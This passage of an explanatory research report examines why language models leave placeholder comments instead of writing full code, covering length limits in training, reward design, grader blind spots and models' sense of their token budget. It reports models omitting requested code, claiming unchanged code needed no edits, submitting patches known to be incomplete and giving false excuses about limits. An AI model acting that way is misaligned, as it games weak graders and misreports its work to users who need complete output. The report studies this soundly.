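The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and each doubling of the count beyond $N$ adds about $0.69\alpha$ to it. The count includes reasoning, messages and commands, so it includes any code the agent writes into a file. Kim and colleagues added this penalty in the third of five rounds because the model's reasoning kept growing, which slowed training. The penalty limited the growth without noticeably harming performance.

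In a command setup that it had not used in training, the trained agent reached the 150-turn limit in 9.8 per cent of runs, compared with 31.6 per cent for the original model. This is evidence that the agent learned to finish, but it doesn't show what giving truncated attempts half credit contributed, because no comparison run scored them differently. The agent also still had limits during testing.

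Leaving out code that the tests check would be a poor way to save tokens, because a failed run gets nothing. But by Kim and colleagues' own measure, the tests covered only 28 to 38 per cent of the requirements in the task descriptions, depending on the round, so an agent could have omitted some of the requested code and still received full credit. The analysis of failures would not reveal such omissions, because it covers only failed runs. It does describe a rare kind of late failure in which the agent submitted a patch after acknowledging that it was incomplete.

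### Human feedback can make answers longer

Training on checkable answers is the newer form of reinforcement learning for language models. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that much of the interest in early 2023 was in learning from human preferences. That method is therefore more relevant to GPT-4 Turbo and other models of its time, and it tends to make answers longer.

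In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models with 7 billion weights in three settings: questions to research on the web, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and conversations. In each setting, they trained a reward model on pairs of answers to predict which one people, voters or an automatic procedure had preferred. They then tried several ways to stop the answers from getting longer. The table gives the average length in tokens. A dash means they report no result, usually because training failed to raise the score.

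| Training | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger penalty for departing from the starting model | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Rescaled scores | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Points deducted for length | – | – | 72 |
| Long answers replaced with others | 127 | – | – |
| Preference pairs balanced by length | – | 148 | 82 |

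Most of these measures reduced the growth, but the answers nearly always ended up longer than at the start. The reward models were the main cause. The longer answer was preferred in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs, but the reward models learned to favour length much more strongly than that suggests. In the web and conversation settings, other language models judged that a reward based on length alone improved the answers almost as much as the full reward model did.

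The exception was the technical setting. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs so that the preferred answer was no more likely to be the longer one, answers there shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred them to answers from standard training. Human-feedback training can therefore make answers longer or shorter, depending on the preferences it uses.

The same model could be trained with both a preference for longer answers and a penalty for truncated ones. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the penalty would not affect a 250-token answer, and the preference could make it longer. But a 600-line file at 10 tokens a line would take 6,000 tokens, so the full answer would always be truncated and penalized. The model might therefore become wordier in ordinary conversation but more inclined to shorten long code. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination.

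### How far do these results apply to code?

The best evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, solving competition mathematics. It supports one step of the explanation, which is that training with a length limit and low scores for answers that exceed it can leave a model in the habit of writing less, even when it has plenty of room. OpenAI has not published the length limits or scores used to train GPT-4 Turbo, so nobody outside the company can check whether its training met these conditions.

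Another difference is that these models were shortening mathematical answers, which have much more text to spare than programs do. A mathematical answer is graded on its last line, and a model can drop a repeated check without changing that line. That is why these models could write half as much and still be right. In a program, the model can write fewer comments or find a more compact design, but a user who wants a 600-line file back with one change needs almost every line of it.

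## Why would a length limit lead to placeholder comments?

A model that has learned to write less has several ways to shorten a 600-line file. It could stop at line 300, offer the rest in a second response, or refuse the job. If the program is new, it could write denser code. A length limit therefore doesn't by itself explain why a model would write "rest of the code unchanged" instead.

When asked for long prose, models often stop early or refuse. For *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for texts of up to 8,192 words. Many answers were far too short, and some falsely stated that the model could not follow the instruction.

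Code probably differs because half a program is of little use. Few programs in a model's training data end in the middle of a function, so the end-of-sequence token is unlikely there. A placeholder comment takes about ten tokens, can stand for hundreds of lines, and lets the file end normally. Splitting the file across two responses requires a second request, and a grader that scores one response at a time would score only half the file.

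Reinforcement learning can make an answer more common only if the model already writes it occasionally. A model probably picks up placeholder comments in pre-training, because programmers abbreviate code in tutorials and forum answers. Imitation and the length limit may therefore work together, although people often treat them as alternative explanations. The model would learn the comments from human examples, and training under a length limit would then reward it for using them.

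### When does leaving code out pay?

The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. Suppose that a grader gives a complete answer a score of 1, a truncated answer $t$ and an elided answer $e$. If the full answer has a probability $p$ of fitting under the limit, a model that tries to write all of it has an average score of:

$$
p + (1-p)\,t
$$

An elided answer is short enough to fit every time, so it always scores $e$. Writing in full is therefore better when:

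$$
p > \frac{e-t}{1-t}
$$

If $t=-1$, the fixed penalty that Huang and colleagues gave to unfinished summaries, and $e=0.4$, the threshold is 1.4 divided by 2, or 0.7. Writing the whole file then gives the higher expected reward only if the file has more than a 70 per cent chance of fitting within the limit.

The model does not have to do this calculation. If elided answers to long requests score higher on average, training makes them more common.

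The chance that a full answer fits within the limit depends on its length, which is uncertain until the model has written it. Suppose the limit is 4,096 tokens and the actual length follows a bell curve centred on the expected length, with a standard deviation of 25 per cent of the expected length.

| Expected tokens | Lines, at 10 tokens each | Chance of fitting | Average score for writing in full | Score for eliding | Better option |
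|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | Nearly 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Write in full |
| 3,500 | 350 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Write in full |
| 3,800 | 380 | 0.62 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Elide |
| 6,000 | 600 | 0.10 | −0.8 | 0.4 | Elide |

Leaving code out becomes the better option at about 3,620 tokens, or roughly 360 lines. This account therefore predicts placeholder comments near the limit and hardly any far below it. A 150-line file would almost certainly fit, so leaving code out would only lower the score.

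With a milder penalty for truncation, files can be slightly longer before placeholders become the better choice. If a truncated answer scores zero, the chance of fitting needed to justify writing in full falls to 0.4. Writing in full is then the better choice up to an expected length of about 4,370 tokens, where the answer is more likely to overrun than to fit. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, describes a length penalty of at most 0.1. With $t=-0.1$, the switch to placeholders comes at about 4,220 tokens.

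A code model with a cruder habit of brevity might abbreviate even a much shorter file, say one of 150 lines. In the mathematics experiments, models learned to write less without learning exactly where the limit was, and their answers shrank even on problems where they had mostly fitted already. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* reports that, in isolated cases, the model resisted producing very long, repetitive output, such as an analysis of hundreds of items one by one. Such a habit could be the cause, but OpenAI does not explain the behaviour. It advises developers to tell the model firmly to write everything out.

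The user who started *Prompts to stop abbreviations in code?* noticed the problem in files of more than 100 lines, and especially beyond 180. At 10 tokens a line, that is only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which seems to favour the cruder habit as the explanation. But the user also believed their version of GPT-4 could handle only about 4,000 tokens at once. If so, a 200-line file and its corrected copy would have filled the context window.

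### What does the grader notice?

The score for an elided answer, $e$, depends on who or what grades it. If $e$ were 0.9 instead of 0.4, and truncation still lost a point, eliding would be the better choice for files of about 2,900 tokens or more. If $e$ were 1, an elided answer would never score worse than a complete one, and even a slight penalty for length would make eliding the better choice for files of any size.

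A person who reads an answer in a chat window may well give it partial credit, because the correction is visible and the placeholder comment makes sense to anyone who has the original file. A reward model may be even less sensitive to how much is missing. *Themis* (2026), a study of reward models for code, found that most of them could not distinguish degrees of partial correctness on one hard test set. Such a model might score a program with five missing functions no lower than a program with one missing function.

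Running the code makes omissions easier to detect. With the unit tests that *StepCoder* (2024) describes, a model receives a reward only after the complete program has run. If a test calls a missing function, the program fails and $e$ is zero. But, as in the *FrogNano* training, leaving out code that the tests don't run does not lower the reward.

Some graders that run code also give credit to programs that fail the tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) sets out a reward in stages:

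| What the program does | Score |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error or cannot run | 0 |
| Has valid Python syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints any output | 0.6 |
| Passes tests | 0.6, plus 0.4 times the share of tests passed |

The reward has these stages so that a model can learn from programs that crash or print nothing. But the shipping-cost answer at the start of the report, which omits nearly all of its file, would score 0.4 because it has valid syntax and runs without printing anything. If a truncated file breaks off mid-statement, as often happens, it would score zero. Under this reward, an elided answer can score higher than a truncated one even though neither does what the user wanted.

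Other graders use static checking, which inspects a program without running it. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models. A reward based on static checking improved three of the models and cut training time by up to half for some. A static check might detect that a program uses a function it never defines, but a placeholder comment is valid syntax, so a simple parser would accept it.

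The strictest graders compare an answer with the correct file. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *AiXapply*, trained a model with 4 billion weights to merge a short code snippet into an existing file and return the complete result. In their main reinforcement-learning run, the reward was:

$$
r=\max(0,\;1-0.25\,a-0.35\,b)
$$

Here $a$ is the number of wrong lines inside the part that should change, and $b$ is the number of lines the model wrongly altered outside it. Three missing lines outside that part are enough to bring the score to zero. Jiang and colleagues also class both leftover placeholder comments and truncation as invalid output.

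The resulting model returned the correct file in 93.8 per cent of tests. A separate version, trained only to imitate complete files, did so in 94.4 per cent. Even a small model can therefore learn to copy out unchanged code reliably, and it can learn this from good examples alone, without a strict grader.

A strict grader also has to avoid scoring truncation below failure. If a failed answer scores zero and a truncated one scores −1, an answer that omits code and fails every test still has a higher expected score than an attempt that will probably run over the limit. Kim and colleagues avoided this by giving half credit to truncated but successful runs, and they also turned off the usual penalty for excessive length. With $t=0.5$ and $e=0$, the threshold is below zero, so writing the code always gives a higher expected score if the tests would fail without it.

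### Does pressure on length make models leave code out?

Two studies directly favored shorter code, and both found less surplus code. *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2023) describes a search procedure that compares many possible continuations while a model writes. The researchers scored programs by the share of tests passed, plus a bonus of at most 0.1 for brevity. In their example, the program shrank from 187 characters to 78 and still passed every test. The search did not change the model's weights, so this result does not show what a model learns from a length limit.

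*IR4RL* (2026) trains models to write code that draws a picture, and the grader compares the picture with a target image. A moderate length penalty shortened the programs and improved several measures of similarity to the target. The original model had often repeated drawing commands that added nothing to the picture, so there was a lot of unnecessary code to remove. In both studies the grader checked what the code did, so a program missing an important part would have lost points.

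The strongest evidence that long code leads to omissions comes from translation. In *LLMigrate*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate parts of the Linux kernel from C into Rust. They counted a translation as "lazy" if the model skipped a substantial block of code or replaced it, sometimes with a brief comment. This happened in 1.67 per cent of translations of fewer than 200 lines and 47.4 per cent of those of about 700 lines.

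They also compared translating a whole module at once with translating it one function at a time, using software that put the pieces together:

| Module | Lines of C | Functions with omissions, whole module at once | Functions with omissions, one function at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| sort | 291 | 25% | 0% |
| ramfs | 637 | 77% | 0% |
| math | 809 | 32% | 6% |

Translating one function at a time nearly eliminated the omissions, but this method also gave the model selected context and several chances to repair its errors. Length alone doesn't explain the differences between modules either. GPT-4o left out far more of *ramfs* than of *math*, even though *math* is longer. The *ramfs* module uses 84 variables and functions from elsewhere in the kernel, compared with 31 for *math*, so it is probably harder to translate.

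Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o left code out to get past Rust's strict compiler, since missing code cannot cause an error. If so, omitting code would be useful even without a length limit. They do not report which version of GPT-4o they used or its output cap. At 10 tokens a line, the *sort* module would need about 2,900 tokens, well under even a 4,096-token cap, yet the model left out parts of a quarter of the module's functions.

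*An Empirical Study of Python Library Migration Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports omissions that were not marked by a comment. The researchers asked models to replace one library with another and change nothing else. Some models, particularly Llama, deleted unrelated code. The other two models often converted only the first part of a large file, and their output then wrongly stated that the rest needed no changes. The researchers speculate that Llama shortened its output because of token limits, but they did not test this by varying the limit.

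No published experiment appears to have trained a model under a length limit and then counted the placeholder comments in its code. This step therefore rests on the reward argument and on results from tasks where something other than the limit could have caused the omissions.

### Could models simply be copying people?

Abbreviating code makes sense in a tutorial, because a reader who has just seen a 100-line class does not need it again to follow a change to one method. Code review comments also usually quote only the lines under discussion. People abbreviate long code more than short code, so imitation alone could produce the rise with file length that Liu and colleagues found.

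Companies that build coding tools have noticed that models write placeholder comments, and they suspect that training is responsible. Continue's post *Instant Apply* says that many models "appear to have been trained" to write these comments in a predictable way. Cursor's *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second* compares models on about 450 edits to files of fewer than 400 lines. GPT-4 left out code and marked the gaps with dots or comments, while Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code out. Cursor graded the edits with a Claude model, which may have favoured its own family, but the scores matched the developers' impressions.

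Both companies' models had probably read many of the same public tutorials, so pre-training alone is a poor explanation for the difference. Cursor suggests that it arose in post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Abbreviated examples, length limits or graders with different tastes could have caused it at that stage. Cursor also thinks that models have seen more whole files than diffs, especially in post-training, so it is less obvious that they would generally prefer partial code.

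Some placeholder code may come from confusion. *RealBench* (2026) tested models on writing whole software projects from a design and found unfinished core modules and placeholder code that did nothing. It suggests that one cause of such errors is that models fail to identify every module in a long prompt. That could explain a missing module, but it is less convincing for a function with the right name and an empty body, because the model evidently identified that the function was needed.

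### Did raters prefer to see only the change?

A rater who reads answers without running them might prefer ten changed lines to a 600-line file that contains them. If so, $e$ is greater than 1 in the reward example, and elision earns more reward at every length. Continue points out that the better answer depends on the interface. Someone who copies and pastes code needs the whole file, but someone with a button that applies the change saves time by reading only the new part.

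*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a similar explanation for short prose. In one of its tests, GPT-4o stopped at about a third of the length requested. The paper speculates that raters had often marked down long-winded answers, but it has no data on the ratings.

Most research on human feedback has found the opposite bias, towards longer answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites Singhal and colleagues' finding that reward models favour longer answers, and notes that language models used as judges do too. It also says studies have repeatedly found that language models write longer code than necessary.

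That evidence does not establish what raters thought about whole-file edits, because they could have liked long explanations and still preferred short code. If raters preferred to see only the change, that would explain comments like "rest of the method unchanged", but not "implement method here", where the user has no earlier version to look at.

### Instructions to be brief

A service can use hidden instructions to ask a model for short answers, and this can accidentally damage its coding work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. The company's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy, so Anthropic added a length rule to the instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent. The rule allowed at most 25 words between tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read and edit files. It also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task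 needed more detail.

Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. After complaints about quality, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the instructions one at a time to measure their effects. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the rule on April 20, four days after introducing it.

This is good evidence that a stated length limit can affect coding even if it does not mention code. But Anthropic does not report that Claude wrote placeholder comments, and two other changes contributed to the wider complaints. A hidden instruction in ChatGPT could not explain the gaps that Aider's developers saw in 2024, because Aider sends the model its own instructions.

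### Tools that ask for placeholder comments

Some coding tools are designed to have the model write placeholder comments. In *Cascaded Code Editing*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite research that an average software update changes only 15 per cent of the code, so a large model that rewrites the whole file uses most of its tokens to copy. They had the large model write a sketch of the changes that left out the unchanged code, and a smaller model merge the sketch into the file. With DeepSeek-R1 as the large model, this cut time by 13 per cent and cost by 19 per cent on Aider's benchmark, and solved more of the tasks.

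Several companies sell or use this arrangement. Relace, which offers a merging model, tells customers they must prompt the large model for abbreviated snippets. Morph, a competitor, supplies a prompt that asks for "// ... existing code ..." wherever code stays the same. Continue gives similar instructions in every chat and uses ordinary software to fill the gaps. When Jiang and colleagues moved the merging in one product to their small model, the average wait fell from 50 seconds to 1.89 seconds.

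If developers also train large models on these formats, the models might use them where no software will fill the gaps. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 extensively on a diff format that normally shows three unchanged lines on each side of an edit. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on a different format, the unified diff. When the prompt did not describe the unified diff, GPT-4.1 often wrote the format from its training instead, and software could apply only 36 per cent of its diffs. Adding a description raised the figure to 79 per cent.

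In another task, the model had to write out the new code in full. When the prompt described the diff format, GPT-4.1's share of exact answers fell from 92 to 81 per cent, and in some cases it returned a diff instead of the code. So a model can respond in a partial format even when the user asked for complete code. But a diff is not a placeholder comment, and these tools and tests date from 2024 or later. They may explain why the habit lasts, but they are weak evidence about what caused it in late 2023.

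### Was the aim to save money?

Many users suspected that OpenAI had shortened answers to save computing power. Its incentive to do so depends on the product. A longer answer to a ChatGPT subscriber, who pays a fixed monthly fee, raises OpenAI's costs without raising its revenue, whereas a developer who pays by the token pays more for a longer answer.

In the December 2023 post that called the change unintentional, OpenAI (2023) also said it had not updated the model since November 11. It later suggested that the differences might be subtle and affect only some prompts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. The Decoder noted that OpenAI released a revised model in January without explaining what it had fixed. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy".

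OpenAI's account, if accurate, rules out a deliberate plan and a change to the model's weights after November 11, but the placeholder comments could still be a side effect of earlier training. A company might set a length limit to keep training affordable and get placeholder comments as an unintended result. The Claude Code episode was similar. Anthropic also denies ever degrading its models on purpose, but its attempt to reduce wordiness made the agent worse at coding.

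Another theory from December 2023 was that the model imitated people who slow down before the holidays. Semafor reported that one developer found answers were 5 per cent shorter when the prompt gave the month as December instead of May. Even if that result held up, the difference would be far too small to explain why a model would write only half a file.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

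The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer changes the limit, the file length, the edit format or the grader. Raising the output limit on an existing model doesn't change its weights, so the useful comparison is with a new model both trained and deployed with a higher limit.

Output limits are now often far above the length of an ordinary program. In *GVS5H*, two GPT-5.6 models had a cap of 128,000 tokens and never reached it in 500 single attempts each. If models like these left gaps in a 600-line file, avoiding truncation could explain the gaps only if the models had been trained under a much lower limit.

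The table gives the predictions. Saving money has no row because it is a motive that a company could act on through several of the other causes.

| Explanation | Higher limit in training and service | Longer file | Short edits instead of a whole file | Training with tests that run all the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding truncation | Elision starts at longer files | Sharp rise near the limit | Nearly disappears | Nearly disappears, unless truncation scores below failure |
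| General habit of brevity | Less elision at all lengths | Gradual rise | Less elision | Less elision |
| Imitation of people | No change | Gradual rise | Fewer "unchanged" comments, but gaps in new code remain | Less elision |
| Raters who want only the change | No change | Rise as the change becomes a smaller part of the file | Nearly disappears | Less elision |
| Instructions to be brief | No change while the instruction remains | Rise | Less elision | Little change, unless training includes such instructions |
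| Habit from editing tools | No change | Rise | Depends on whether the format uses placeholder comments | Less elision, unless software fills the gaps before testing |

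## Does a model know how much room it has left?

If a model leaves code out only when a file would overrun the limit, it must have some way to distinguish files that fit from those that don't. With a 600-line file and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model would have to predict that the full answer will take about 6,000 tokens, track how much it has already written, and have some information about the limit in force. Learned budgeting in the strong sense, where a model fits each answer to the room available, requires all three abilities. A model with a fixed habit of brevity might write "rest of the code unchanged" under any limit, without using any of these abilities.

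### Forecasting the length of an answer

As a model processes a prompt, it turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to predict something from these numbers, such as how long the answer will be. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about length, although the model may not use it.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the length of a chat model's answer from its activations just before it began to answer. They tested four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the predictions correlated strongly with the number of tokens the models went on to write. The correlation was weaker for the base versions, which had no chat training. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model where answers stop.

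When Dong and colleagues asked the same models to state how many tokens their answers would take, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better. A model's statements about the length of its answer are therefore weak evidence of what its activations contain.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured the size of the errors. They compared a simple probe with a baseline that always guesses the median length for the type of task. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

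| Task | Average error of the baseline, in tokens | Average error of the probe, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 150 | 5 |
| Counting up to a given number | 150 | 30 |
| School mathematics | 59 | 42 |
| Competition mathematics | 166 | 115 |
| Multiple-choice questions with reasoning | 204 | 117 |
| Long reasoning problems | 212 | 142 |
| Trivia | 58 | 44 |

Across three models, the probe's error was 12 to 43 per cent smaller than the baseline's on everything except counting. On school mathematics, where Llama's answers averaged about 227 tokens, the probe was off by about 19 per cent. That is roughly the uncertainty assumed in the earlier example of when leaving code out is worthwhile.

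Some of this information is easy to get from the prompt. A statistical model that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement on school mathematics. No forecast can be perfect, because the same prompt produces answers of different lengths. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each school problem, a typical answer was 30 to 35 tokens away from the median for its problem.

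None of these tasks involved writing code. Merzouk and colleagues also stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens and discarded the unfinished ones, which removed about a third of Llama's answers to the long reasoning problems. A 600-line file would be about six times as long as the longest answer they kept. But a request to return a file with one change is more like counting down from 300 than solving a word problem, because the prompt almost determines the length of the answer. Forecasts might therefore be better for whole-file edits than for new programs.

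### Keeping track while writing

A model processes text in successive layers, so information that appears in an early layer has needed little processing. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du et al., 2026) trained probes on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the length of an answer. At the answer's last token, the probes were accurate from the second layer onwards. At the first token, where predicting the length meant forecasting it, they failed in the early layers and began to work only around the tenth. Tracking the length of an answer therefore seems to be easier for the model than forecasting it, probably because the model already receives information about each token's position.

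The forecast also changes as the answer develops. Merzouk and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how many tokens remained at each point in the answer. They compared it with a countdown that took the forecast made before the answer began and subtracted one for each token. On school mathematics, the second probe was off by 37 tokens on average and the countdown by 44. The probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and task.

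In Qwen3-4B's answers, the probe's length estimate jumped by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", which often begins a correction. The model's internal state may have changed to reflect the extra work ahead, or the probe may only have learned to associate that word with longer answers.

To test whether such information can affect what a model writes, Merzouk and colleagues altered Llama's activations in the direction that the probe associated with length. Average answers ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, depending on the size and direction of the change, compared with 227 without any change. Altering the activations can therefore control length, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses this information. The researchers also did not test whether random changes of the same size would have had a similar effect.

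Zhang and colleagues found that training models to count the words in their own answers did almost nothing by itself to help them write to a given length. One model's score on LIFEBench, a test of length control, rose from 46.0 to 46.8 out of 100, and another's fell from 40.9 to 40.7. But reinforcement learning on length worked better after the counting practice, by 3.9 points on average. Training counting and length control together raised four models' scores from 41–54 to 66–81.

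*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports that models also controlled length better when software inserted a length count at the ends of sentences as they wrote. If models already kept an accurate count and acted on it, the inserted counts would add little.

### What does the model read about its limit?

A forecast and a running count help a model little unless it knows the limit. Anthropic's *Messages* reference page defines the maximum-tokens setting as an absolute ceiling and notes that models may stop before they reach it. Like the OpenAI and Anthropic pages described earlier, it gives no reason to think that a model can see the limit.

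Anthropic documents two kinds of budget that its models can read. One is the space left in the context window, which a model can track through context awareness, described in Anthropic's *Context windows*. The other is the task budget.

| Setting | What it covers | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| `max_tokens` | One response | Nothing, as far as the documentation shows |
| Context awareness | The whole conversation, input and output | The total at the start, then an update after each tool call |
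| Task budget | All the new text in one task, including reasoning and the results of tools | A running countdown |

A model can't learn from either budget how much it may write in its next response. It could have 900,000 tokens left in its context window and still hit an output cap of 4,096 tokens.

Anthropic's minimum task budget is 20,000 tokens, or about 2,000 lines of code. In June 2026, Anthropic warned developers that if a budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours, Claude might refuse the job, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. The warning does not mention placeholder comments.

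A model can also learn a limit that is never stated in its input, as Hermes 4 did, and that limit may be out of date by the time someone uses the model.

### Training a model to keep to a stated budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to read a budget and keep to it. They started with a reasoning model that had 1.5 billion weights and had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics. To each problem they added the instruction "Think for $n$ tokens", choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was:

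$$
r = c - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n_{\text{actual}}|
$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens longer or shorter than the target scores 0.7. It would have to miss the target by more than 3,333 tokens to score less than a wrong answer of exactly the target length.

The target changed from problem to problem, so the model could earn the full reward only by using the number in the prompt. ThinkPrune's prompts also stated a limit, but it stayed the same throughout each training stage, so the model could adapt without using it.

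On mathematics problems, the average length of L1's answers was within about 3 per cent of the target. This figure overstates the model's control, because answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which doesn't let them cancel, was 18 per cent, and further training reduced it to 10 per cent. Control was worse on unfamiliar material. The average length missed the target by 21 per cent on general reasoning and 41 per cent on general knowledge, mostly because the model didn't need a large budget for factual questions.

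Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second version to treat the number as a maximum. In training, a wrong answer scored zero, and a correct answer scored 0.5 if it was exactly at the limit and more the shorter it was, up to 1. This version was about as accurate as a comparison model trained with a 4,000-token context window and no stated budget. So a model can learn to stay within a budget without trying to use all of it.

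Shorter answers contained less checking, as in the earlier mathematics experiments. Words associated with checking and self-correction were roughly twice as frequent in answers of about 4,000 tokens as in answers of about 500. With small budgets, the model often followed its reasoning with only the final answer.

The method worked less well on a larger model. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used it to train QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion weights, on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. They made the task easier by using only a few target lengths, with four from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens in one run and five from 2,000 to 10,000 in the main run. The penalty per token was the same as in L1.

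The model got better at solving problems, but the length penalty fell slowly, and neither run produced a model that kept strictly to its budget. The penalty had fallen much faster in trial runs on models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Jaghouar and colleagues think the main runs, which fitted into two weeks, were too short. They leave open whether a heavier penalty would have helped. They tested the finished model only with the longest target, 10,000 tokens, because its control over length had changed so little.

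Others have used the same approach in models intended for wide use. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model for about 300 steps with L1's exact-length reward and about 100 with its maximum-length reward, using five token budgets from 1,024 to 16,384.

These experiments make it seem less likely that models budget precisely around a hidden limit. A 32-billion-weight model did not learn to keep to its limit in the time available, even with the number in every prompt and a penalty for each token of error. The task is harder when the limit is hidden, though a model could still learn to write less in general, which requires much less precision.

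### Mistaken beliefs about the limit

A model can also act as if it had run out of room when it hasn't. Calling this a "belief" means only that the model's text or behaviour fits a particular limit.

In August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison wanted a response long enough to prove that his software could handle Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new output cap. Anthropic had recently raised the cap to 8,192 tokens, from 4,096 for the earlier Claude 3 models. Willison asked Claude to repeat an earlier message ten times (Willison 2024, *llm-claude-3 0.4.1*). Claude instead described an assistant repeating the message "multiple times", then apologised for having reached the limit on a single response. The whole reply was about 200 words long, roughly 3 per cent of the cap.

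Willison then asked for a document in French, a Spanish translation of the French, and an English translation of the Spanish, and insisted on full translations with no summaries. The reply was 6,162 tokens long, which showed that Claude could write far more than it had in the earlier reply and could exceed the old 4,096-token cap.

It is less clear why the reply was short. Claude may have stopped because it was mistaken about its limit, or it may have skipped a tedious task for another reason and then given a plausible excuse. The poor self-estimates that Dong and colleagues recorded are a reason not to accept the apology as an explanation. The translation request also differed from the earlier one in its task and its emphasis on completeness, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of Claude's belief about its limit.

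### The Devin case

Better evidence comes from *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. It reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to treat its context window as nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition named this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though it gave very precise estimates.

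Instructions at the start of the conversation were not enough to stop this, so the developers added reminders at the end of the prompt too. They also found a simpler remedy, which was to use a test version of the model with a context window of 1 million tokens but limit Devin to 200,000. The model then behaved normally.

This is close to the experiment one would want, because the usable room stayed at about 200,000 tokens while the apparent room grew fivefold. Anthropic's documentation suggests why it worked. A model with context awareness receives the size of its context window at the start of a conversation, so a larger stated total would make the same usage look like a smaller fraction. However, Cognition does not report how many tasks were left unfinished before and after the change, or describe a controlled comparison. It also does not explain how the model could underestimate its remaining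 room if it was receiving accurate updates.

Anthropic presents context awareness as a solution to this kind of guessing. It says it trains Claude to use the figures precisely and to persist with a task until the end. Its June 2026 documentation does not mention Cognition's report. The documentation lists context awareness only for Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, although the same page covers newer models such as Fable 5. It also lists a 200,000-token window for Sonnet 4.5, so Cognition's remedy no longer appears to be available for that model. For most newer models, including Fable 5.2, Anthropic offers task budgets, which developers must switch on.

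A task budget can also mislead a model. Suppose a developer gives Claude a budget of 100,000 tokens and Claude uses 5,000. If the developer's software then reports 95,000 remaining but also resends the whole conversation, the service can count those 5,000 tokens twice. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that this mistake makes the countdown fall too fast, so Claude finishes earlier than the real budget requires. The cause of the early finish is clear in this case because the false number is in the text Claude reads.

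### Do omissions grow with the conversation?

Some users report that models leave out more as a conversation gets longer. Schmalbach's *The New Claude 3.5 Sonnet is Lazy When Given Large Context* describes a model that first split its work into smaller pieces, then inserted placeholders that began "Continue with", and finally only asked whether to proceed. The post is one user's account, with no counts or comparison, and its example is an article rather than a program.

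A growing belief that space was running out would explain this pattern, but so would other causes. Anthropic notes that accuracy and recall decline as the input gets longer. The model may also copy earlier placeholders in the conversation, just as it copies other features of the text.

A model may also get information about its limit from an answer that was cut off. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a user reports that after a coding tool cut off a long answer, the model detected the truncation and started again, trying to compress the work to fit. This too is only an anecdote, and the user blamed the version of the tool, not the model. But the mechanism is plausible, because a model normally has no information about its output cap, and a truncated answer that stays in the conversation is evidence of one. The cap could then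 lead the model to leave code out of its next answer without any change to its weights.

### A belief can outlast the limit

If a model omits code because of its estimate of the limit, raising the real limit might not stop the omissions. The larger context window helped Devin even though Cognition did not let the agent use the extra space. Doubling a service's output cap could also have no effect if the model's instructions still gave an old figure or the model had learned one in training. To separate the two causes, a developer could vary the number in the prompt and the actual cap one at a time.

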